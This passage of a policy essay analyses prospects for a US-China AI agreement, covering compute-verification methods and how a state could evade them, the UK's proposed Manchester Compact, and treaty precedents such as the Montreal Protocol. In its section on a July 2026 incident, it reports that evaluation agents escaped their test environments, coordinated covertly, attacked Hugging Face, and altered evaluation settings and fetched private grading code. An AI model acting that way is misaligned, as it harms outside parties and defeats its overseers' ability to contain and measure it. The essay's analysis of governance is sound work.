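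A package deal might change what China would accept. Industrial planners who would reject a limit on its own might support one that came with access to better chips. Putnam calls this kind of trade "synergistic linkage", because the foreign deal gives domestic groups something they could not get by bargaining among themselves. But adding more chips to the package would probably reduce support for it in the Senate while increasing support in Beijing.

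### Did the July attack create political will?

Many people expect governments to act only after a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers a partial test. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its agents got out of their test environments and broke into the platform. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not at stealing the answers. OpenAI says five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

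OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and Amodei cited it when he called for pacing. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Diplomats also responded. In September the UN's scientific panel on AI published an account of the attack. France then used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the same day, 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier.

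Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, were among the speakers at the council, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman said companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.

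The American position hardly changed. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later, soon after the attack, he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration distrusts international bodies partly because it believes China has growing influence over them, according to the think tank CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That may be why it agreed to an incident channel with Beijing in the same week that it resisted rules at the UN.

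Even the channel may be less a result of the attack than its timing suggests, because Trump and Xi had already agreed to an AI dialogue in May, two months earlier. The attack probably made incident warnings seem more urgent, but no one can say whether the two governments would have agreed to the channel without it. The attack's effects on companies, courts and the Security Council's agenda are much clearer. By early December it had not led to a federal safety law, a Chinese rule for in-house models or any limit that both countries accepted.

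The attack may have been too small to have a greater effect. It caused little economic damage, and an American company's agents had attacked a platform based mainly in the United States, so Chinese leaders could treat it as an American failure. In Putnam's framework, the attack made having no deal look worse, but not by enough, and not equally in Washington and Beijing.

A larger shock wouldn't necessarily lead to restraint. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by creating NASA and spending more on science and missiles. An AI disaster might bring Washington and Beijing together if it looked like an accident either country could have suffered, but it could speed up the race if it looked like an attack or revealed how far ahead a rival was. That's a good reason to draft rules and build an incident channel beforehand, while investigators still have time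 to argue about what counts as an accident.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

A US senator or a Chinese general may find a proposal easier to accept from a third country, such as Britain, than from the rival government. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker and said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

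On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out its four parts: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The day before, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that no known method could ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their further warning that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The letter strengthened Burnham's case but can't have prompted the plan, which he had announced two months earlier.

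The G20's advantages as a venue are that the United States and China are both members and that it is smaller than the UN, which Washington distrusts. But it works by consensus, and because its declarations aren't legally binding, the compact would at most be a political understanding. Attendance isn't certain either, since the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg.

Some of the four parts would be easier to agree on than others. Both governments already say they want human control, as long as it is loosely defined, and China would welcome a promise to share AI's benefits. Washington and Beijing have agreed in principle to report incidents to each other, so Burnham could try to extend this reporting to other countries. Independent checks would be the most valuable part and the hardest to get, because they would let outsiders judge American and Chinese developers.

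Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Its headline, "coalition of the willing", suggests a fallback in which Britain proceeds with whichever countries agree. Those countries could test common reporting rules and inspection methods. But if the United States and China both stayed out, the compact would not include the governments with authority over most frontier developers.

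Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has put international agreement ahead of a British AI bill. That decision also gives up a possible source of leverage. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require independent checks of at least one leading developer without waiting for the G20. Burnham could then ask other governments to copy an existing law, and they could see how its checks worked.

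## Could each side check that the other is complying?

Burnham's independent checks would have to work even if governments and companies tried to defeat them. So would the enforceable brakes that Wagman proposes as a substitute for trust between Washington and Beijing. Distrust need not prevent a deal if each government can reliably detect cheating, but without that ability, a deal may be out of reach even if both governments and their developers are willing to make one.

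Most proposals check compliance by monitoring compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". It is easier to monitor than code, which fits on a portable disk, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips that use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

### What there is to check

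Governments would start by declaring their countries' large data centres and what the chips in them do. Inspectors would then look for false declarations and for anything missing. They might check five things, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

- how many advanced chips a country has, and where they are
- how large its training runs are
- what kind of work the chips are doing, such as training a model or serving customers
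- whether developers have run the required safety tests on the models they actually use
- whether AI systems are doing research that makes AI more capable

| Method | What it reveals | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Usable now for new chips, with gaps for old ones | Size and location of data centres |
| Location features in chips | Roughly where a known chip is | Early versions exist, but owners may tamper with them | Location of data centres |
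| Satellites | Large data centres | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Little |
| Power monitoring | Heavy, steady electricity use, and perhaps the type of work | Usable now if no one disguises the work | How busy a site is |
| Site inspections | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Usable now if the host agrees | Site layout and security, perhaps code |
| Records of computing work | What a developer trained or ran, and with how much compute | Needs more research and testing | Model weights, code and data |
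| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Usable now, with unknown reliability | Whatever the person knows |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and each sale updates the record. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). China would also have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips, because records of exports from Taiwan would not cover those chips.

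Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the large sites it had identified held only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

A location feature can help prove where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could expose a chip that its owner had registered in Brazil but moved to China. But anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else, and a disconnected chip would not reply.

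The Institute for Progress wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips, mainly to prevent smuggling. An American security feature would be hard to turn into one that both countries trust. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation.

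Each country can use satellites to search for data centres without the host's permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and may have a row of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, which is unusual. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that identifies data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. This was only one test, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

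Electricity records help at about the same scale, but a steady 10 MW load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large university campus. A cheating government could make its utilities falsify the records.

### Could a country hide a frontier training run?

A training run at California's threshold takes 10²⁶ operations. We assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about the rate of an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed.

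- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips

The site would use about 29 MW. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, the chips alone would cost around $900 million. The site would probably be visible in satellite images if no one had tried to hide it. But a government could build it underground, or beside a smelter to disguise its electricity use and heat. Koopmanschap and Barten say that concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A million unaccounted-for chips could fill about 34 sites like the one in the example.

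A cheater willing to take 300 days could do the same training at a smaller site, with about 9,600 chips using slightly less than 10 MW. A government could also divide the chips among 30 ordinary-looking buildings, although training across distant sites is slower and more people would have to keep the secret.

Better training methods make a training run even easier to hide. With a threefold gain in efficiency, a developer would need a third of the operations to reach the same capability, or about 9,600 chips for 100 days. That gain would take a year at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, or less than six months at the Institute for Progress's tenfold annual rate. The run would then use 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. After a second threefold gain, the developer would need about 3,200 chips.

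Lowering the threshold keeps up with better methods but makes hidden violations harder to find. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, takes only about 290 of these chips for 100 days. Satellites couldn't reliably find a site that small, so the treaty depends on tracking almost every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail.

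### Checking what known chips are doing

A cheater may not need a secret site. A declared data centre with 300,000 chips could carry out the training run in the example using less than a tenth of its capacity, while its owner told inspectors that all the chips were serving customers.

Visiting inspectors can count chips and confirm that they are off. But a developer can stop a training run and delete the files within minutes, so inspectors who arrive the next day may find no trace of it. Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring on site. Under their proposal, if inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

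Power meters could help distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training usually draws more power, with peaks when thousands of chips work in step. The Institute for Progress says early evidence suggests that telling them apart may be trivial if no one is trying to hide anything. It is still unclear whether this works when a developer disguises training as inference.

A stronger method is for the developer to save its code, its data and snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors then pick parts of the run at random, repeat them on chips they trust, and compare the results with the developer's records. If 5 percent of the recorded steps are false and inspectors repeat 60 steps, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one false step. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, because chips can produce slightly different numbers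 from the same calculation.

Spot checks can expose false records but not unrecorded work, so inspectors also have to estimate how much computing the site did and compare this with the declared total. If their estimate could be wrong by 10 percent, a site with 300,000 chips could hide the work of 30,000, which is enough for the training run in the example.

Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by recording the data that moves between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adding network taps that both sides have examined. Some could be fitted to existing equipment, but the strongest versions would need new hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes computing fingerprints, or short codes, from all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would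 provide evidence about declared chips but would not help find undeclared ones.

Records of computing work are much more sensitive than a list of data centres because they may contain model weights and training methods, which a rival could use to catch up. A rival could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

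Safety testing raises the same problem. A developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and an inspector doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass. A hardware feature called Confidential Computing is designed to keep both secret. Both sides put encrypted information into a chip that runs only a program they have examined, and the chip releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But current versions are probably hackable, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and a country might suspect the chip's manufacturer of helping its rival.

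Confidential testing could prove that a particular model passed a particular test, which would be better than taking a company's word for it. But the test might still be a poor one, and the model might behave differently when it isn't being tested.

### What insiders could reveal

Whistleblowers can report both secret sites and misuse of declared ones, and they need no new technology to do so. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

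A large project is harder to keep secret. If each member of staff independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 percent with 200 staff and 18 percent with 20. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower. Automation also makes whistleblowers less useful, because AI systems can replace most of the people who might report a violation.

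Spies and intercepted messages can also reveal violations, and a government can use them without the other side's consent. But it may be unable to prove an accusation to anyone else without exposing its source. A short-notice inspection could then settle whether the accusation is true. Scher points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such inspections anywhere in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

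### Why limits on training miss part of the progress

Even a perfectly enforced training limit would not stop all progress, because existing models can do AI research. A model may give better answers when it has more time to reason, and developers can train another model on those answers.

Many experiments are also far too small to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers had made about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than 8 H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. That number of operations is a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold, and 8 of the chips in the example would take less than four days to perform them.

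Inspectors could require automatic filters that search users' requests and models' answers for forbidden research. Developers already use similar filters to prevent other kinds of misuse. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so nearly every cluster would need a filter. Users could also disguise forbidden research as ordinary programming.

Inspectors may find it easier to detect secret discoveries when someone tries to use them. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a lot of chips to test its ideas. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for previously unknown methods. A country could still use its discoveries at secret sites, but using them in its largest data centres would carry a serious risk of detection.

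Governments would also have to define the forbidden research precisely enough for inspectors to recognize it. The Institute for Progress gives the example of a rule that allows a type of training only if it is meant to make a model better aligned. It warns that such a rule may be impossible to verify even in principle, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable.

### Are existing methods good enough for a first agreement?

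Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but warn that advances in AI could change this. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect monitoring of known sites to work, because inspectors can cut the power if every other check fails. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as usable in less than a year. On this view, governments could begin with inspectors, satellites, chip records and informants, and improve the technology later.

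Others think the technology needs much more work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that aren't yet good enough, including meters inside chips and mathematical proofs that a training run followed the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that countries could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance, but that cheaters will be able to get around the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Methods built into chips would probably take years to spread, because manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and owners might have to replace old ones.

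Chinese and Western researchers reached a similarly cautious conclusion in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November. They write that the methods vary in maturity and that it will take more research and testing to find ones both countries would accept.

The disagreement is partly about what a first agreement would limit. Existing methods could check compliance with a simple rule that chips must be off, at least at known sites. They can't yet reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work in a busy data centre whose owner is trying to deceive inspectors. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a post by the blogger David (in Somerville), says that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools are "what would let data centers turn back on". Pacing would keep data centres running,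 so it depends on those tools far more than a halt does.

The optimistic estimates also leave out much of the political difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Inspectors can't cut the power if soldiers keep them out, though refusing to admit them would itself be a strong warning.

A more modest first agreement could rely on existing tools. Each government could declare its data centres above 10 MW, give notice of large training runs, and let the other check the list against satellite images. This would not slow either side's AI development, and each could still hide sites. But it would expose few secrets and give inspectors a starting point before millions more untracked chips entered use.

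### What a joint trial would have to show

The Institute for Progress's proposed contest with mock agreements is the closest thing to a design for a joint trial. Each team would run real AI work on a small cluster, probably below 1 MW, under rules such as "only inference is allowed". The institute also wants to build a full data centre to test how the methods work together. It admits that US government involvement might make other governments trust the technology less, so Chinese engineers would need to help design a joint version from the start.

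The main test would be whether inspectors could find forbidden training runs that skilled engineers had disguised. In Gan's model, a detection chance of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating. If inspectors caught three disguised runs out of three, they could be 95 percent confident that their chance of detecting such a run was above 32 percent. To be equally confident that it was above 90 percent, they would have to catch 29 out of 29. A small trial could therefore meet Gan's standard but still not satisfy a government that feared missing even one violation.

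Repeated false alarms might also lead one of the rival governments to leave the agreement. If inspectors checked 500 data centres every month and wrongly reported 1 percent of them each time, they would make 60 false accusations a year. The trial would need to measure how quickly a second check could clear a wrongly accused site.

Each country would also have to test the monitoring equipment by trying to fool it and to steal secrets through it. The Institute for Progress warns that some verification devices could give hackers a new way into a data centre. To guard against backdoors, the two countries could order more devices than they need, let each side choose some at random to take apart, and install the others. The equipment would have to work on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, or one country's data centres would be easier to check than the other's.

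A trial at declared data centres would not test whether the governments could find secret ones. To test that, each government could hide a small cluster and challenge the other to find it, but finding it might reveal how good the searcher's spies and satellites are. Even a successful trial could lead them to overestimate the chance of detection, since neither government is likely to show the other its best methods of cheating.

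## How industry consent and political will combined in earlier treaties

American chemical companies held trial inspections at their own plants and then backed a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. A few years later, American drug companies resisted routine visits to their plants, and talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed. Governments had done a lot to change what the companies stood to gain or lose, so industry consent depended partly on political will. Nor did every treaty need that consent, since the United States and the Soviet Union restricted nuclear tests in 1963 almost without involving private industry.

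### Montreal and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but campaigned against regulation in the meantime.

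The US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Britain and France, home to some of DuPont's main rivals, imposed no comparable ban. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because the US acted alone. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. The pressure for regulation soon eased, because scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont then dropped its research on substitutes, after spending about $70 million on it.

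British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, and then DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000.

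Expected profits from substitutes may explain why DuPont could afford to agree to restrictions on CFCs, but not why it did so in 1986. Ordinary CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much. Few customers would pay that unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont said in its September 1986 statement that substitutes could be available in about five years if markets or regulators provided the incentive. The timing needs another explanation because the company had already identified possible substitutes by 1980 and shelved them.

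Fear of national rules better explains the timing. By mid-1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager and the Alliance's director both thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. After its experience with spray cans, DuPont had good reason to prefer a treaty that also bound its European competitors.

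DuPont said that it had followed the science. Its researchers found in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, but no one had yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Science much better explains DuPont's 1988 decision to stop making CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the chairman had refused to end production only three weeks earlier. Then an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3 percent over some densely populated areas. But DuPont's managers also expected the findings to bring stricter rules, and they wanted credit for moving first.

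Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. The timing fits, since none of the three had been enough to change DuPont's position earlier. The industry was never unanimous, though, and governments signed the treaty even though the French producer Atochem opposed it until the end of the negotiations. DuPont also could not control later US policy. In 1990 Congress taxed its windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes it had planned to sell.

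Members of the protocol report their production and trade each year and restrict trade with non-members. It has no permanent inspectors, but scientists can detect large-scale cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

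### The chemical weapons ban

Governments started negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in the early 1970s. In 1978 the US delegation invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, to advise it. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) credits this early invitation with building trust on both sides.

The companies earned very little from chemical weapons, so they were not giving up an important product. They also had a reputation to repair after making Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. They worried most that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets, so they helped negotiators design "managed access", in which a plant may cover equipment and lock away documents but must try to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. The association tested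 the rules in seven trial inspections, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House campaign sheet.

Industry support did not bring a quick agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) attributes the final progress to the end of the Cold War, Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, and the 1991 Gulf War. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and countries began signing it in January 1993.

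The US Senate took another four years to approve the treaty. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, campaigned against it. To get a vote, President Clinton's administration agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department, and Clinton promised to consider withdrawing if other members abused the treaty's trade provisions. The Senate attached 28 conditions and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997 (Leklem 1997, *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*). All 45 Democrats voted for it, along with 29 of the 55 Republicans (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 51*). The treaty needed 67 votes, so it would have failed if eight of those Republicans had voted no.

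Tucker calls the industry's endorsement crucial, which is plausible given that margin. Chemical companies could assure senators that they could accept inspections, and warn that staying out of the treaty would put $500–600 million of trade a year at risk, because members had to restrict trade with non-members. But Trent Lott, the Republican leader, said he had relied on the advice of senior military commanders, and also cited the credibility of American commitments. No one can say how many of the 29 would have voted yes without the industry's endorsement.

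The treaty requires companies to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. The White House expected it to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies, and over 90 percent of them to do little more than fill in a two-page form each year. Even with this support, Congress did not pass the law setting out companies' duties until October 1998. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* points out that during the delay, companies were willing to comply but had no guidelines for doing so.

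By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, so the treaty has worked much better at eliminating declared weapons than at stopping a government determined to cheat.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspection system. In January 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits.

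Drug companies were willing to accept some inspections. In 1996 their American trade group, PhRMA, supported the aims of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol but wanted inspectors to come only after a specific accusation, and only if three quarters of a governing council agreed. It feared that routine visits would expose secrets and damage reputations. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the microbe used to make human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. PhRMA representatives and independent scientists agreed on annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but not on routine visits, in a joint article published in August 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues).

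The chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text in March 2001. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said no amendment could make it acceptable. The negotiators then failed to agree even on a final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001).

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the draft protocol would not help verify compliance and would put military and business secrets at risk. He called it "incorrect" to say that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, according to USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). His former deputy, Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, instead blames a negotiating mandate that allowed governments to pursue incompatible aims. Russia wanted definitions that Ward suspects would have protected a secret weapons programme. Iran, China and others wanted to weaken export controls. Because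 the talks required consensus, any of them could have blocked an agreement.

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a scientist who campaigned for the protocol, puts most of the blame on the US government. In *Allergic Reaction*, she accuses US officials of encouraging companies to object and then using their objections as "a shield for unstated government policy concerns". She notes that European drug companies, often parts of the same multinationals, cooperated with their governments.

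Ward and Mahley were defending their government, and Rosenberg was defending a text she had worked for, but none of them treats the drug companies as decisive. The details support them on this point. The United States rejected Tóth's text even though it already exempted most drug factories from declaration, let the host country control access, and banned sampling during routine visits. PhRMA had also supported the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, including its inspections.

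Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a few kilograms of dried anthrax are enough for an attack, whereas a militarily useful stock of nerve gas weighs tons. The Pentagon doubted that any inspections could solve this problem and wanted to protect its own biodefence work. Industry opposition probably helped weaken the draft and would have made ratification harder. But even if every drug company had supported the protocol, the Pentagon, Russia and Iran would still have objected.

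Tucker suggests that the White House made matters worse by largely excluding drug companies from its planning, when chemical companies had not been shut out this way two decades earlier. That is a good argument for consulting companies early, but the two cases differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from them how much consultation would have achieved.

### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

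The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Less than ten months after the crisis, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space.

The speed is a little misleading, because officials and scientists had already done much of the work. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*. In 1958 Soviet and Western scientists agreed on a system for monitoring a test ban. Goodby, a former American arms negotiator, writes that the governments were close to a treaty in 1960 until the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The missile crisis gave both leaders a strong reason to finish that work.

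The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty needed little consent from private industry, because governments owned the weapons and were the only customers for tests. President Kennedy still had to win support at home. Some weapons scientists opposed the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only with safeguards, including a vigorous programme of underground testing. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

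Negotiators had failed to agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they left those tests out. Leaving them out made the treaty easy to verify, because each side could detect most other tests from a distance with its own instruments, but it also limited what the treaty achieved. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but France and China did not join, and underground testing continued for three decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2013). The United States carried out more tests after signing it than before. The hotline, like the US-China incident channel of 2026, limited no weapons, but Washington used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent Moscow from misreading American fleet movements, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

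### What the four cases support

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical weapons | Biological protocol | Hotline and test ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | Ozone theory 1974, DuPont's shift 1986, treaty 1987 | Industry advises from 1978, treaty 1993, Senate vote 1997 | Talks 1995, US rejection 2001 | Test-ban talks 1958, crisis 1962, agreements 1963 |
| Industry | Opposed, then mostly in favour | In favour, and helped design inspections | Accepted some inspections, opposed routine visits | Little private stake |
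| Governments | US pushed for cuts, Europe was reluctant | Broad support, with a hard fight in the Senate | Divided, with the US and Russia both objecting | Both leaders wanted a deal |
| Checks | National reports, trade limits, air measurements | Declarations and inspections | Declarations and visits, never adopted | Each side's own instruments |
| Result | Near-complete phase-out | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some cheating | No protocol | Less fallout, but testing continued underground |
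| What moved first | Government pressure | Governments, which then brought industry in | Governments, which never agreed | Governments |

In all four cases, governments acted before companies consented. DuPont changed its position after the EPA had regulated one use of its product and threatened to regulate the rest. The chemical makers joined talks that were already under way. This is evidence that governments don't have to wait for companies to agree. But they may still need some industry support, because none of these treaties imposed major costs on a private industry that was united against it.

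Companies can also have more influence after a treaty is signed than before. Falkner argues that chemical firms largely determined how fast governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol, because the firms controlled the technology that would replace CFCs. Governments could sign over Atochem's objections, but they never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on industry to replace CFCs in products such as refrigerators.

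Political will was necessary every time, since only governments can sign treaties, but it was not always enough to win domestic approval. In 1963 and 1997, presidents had to offer concessions to generals or senators who had no commercial interest in the outcome.

Four cases can't establish a rule, especially when they are famous and mostly successful. In each one, industry's attitude, the difficulty of inspection and relations between governments changed together, so no one can separate their effects. Choosing different cases could also change the conclusion. Governments adopted the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2003 despite years of lobbying by cigarette companies, and more than 180 parties have joined. Including it would make industry consent look less important, though the United States has never ratified the treaty.

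### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI resembles the successful cases in two ways. CFCs had fewer than half a dozen major producers, about as many as the United States has frontier AI developers. Large training runs also depend on a visible input, specialized chips. In a 2023 study of what nuclear verification could teach about AI, Mauricio Baker concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking such chips would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed.

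AI developers also have different interests from one another, as CFC producers did. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for coalitions of "the green and the greedy", in which campaigners ally with companies that expect to gain from regulation. Karpf argues that mandatory testing would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. If so, that is a reason to scrutinize the company's proposals, but the advantage may also make its support reliable.

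The comparison is weakest on commercial value. DuPont could give up CFCs because they were a marginal part of a large business and it had something more profitable to sell. More capable models are the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI, and no one has offered them a substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that the Montreal Protocol was a poor guide to climate policy, where the costs of action would be concentrated and the benefits widely spread. The costs and benefits of pacing AI development would be distributed in the same way.

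AI inspections might resemble those for chemical weapons or those for biological weapons, depending on what governments want to limit. A frontier training run, like nerve gas production, needs a large facility, where managed access might protect a developer's secrets. Small experiments that improve training methods are more like biological research, because they need little equipment and the same work can be harmless or dangerous. Even the two weapons treaties offer limited lessons for each other. In 2000, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, cautioned against drawing firm conclusions about biological inspections from companies' experience with chemical ones.

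AI also changes much faster than diplomats usually work. The chemical weapons talks, for example, took two decades. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution because a two-thirds majority of its members can tighten limits on substances it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could use a similar procedure to lower compute thresholds as training methods improve, but governments would have to accept in advance that others might outvote them.

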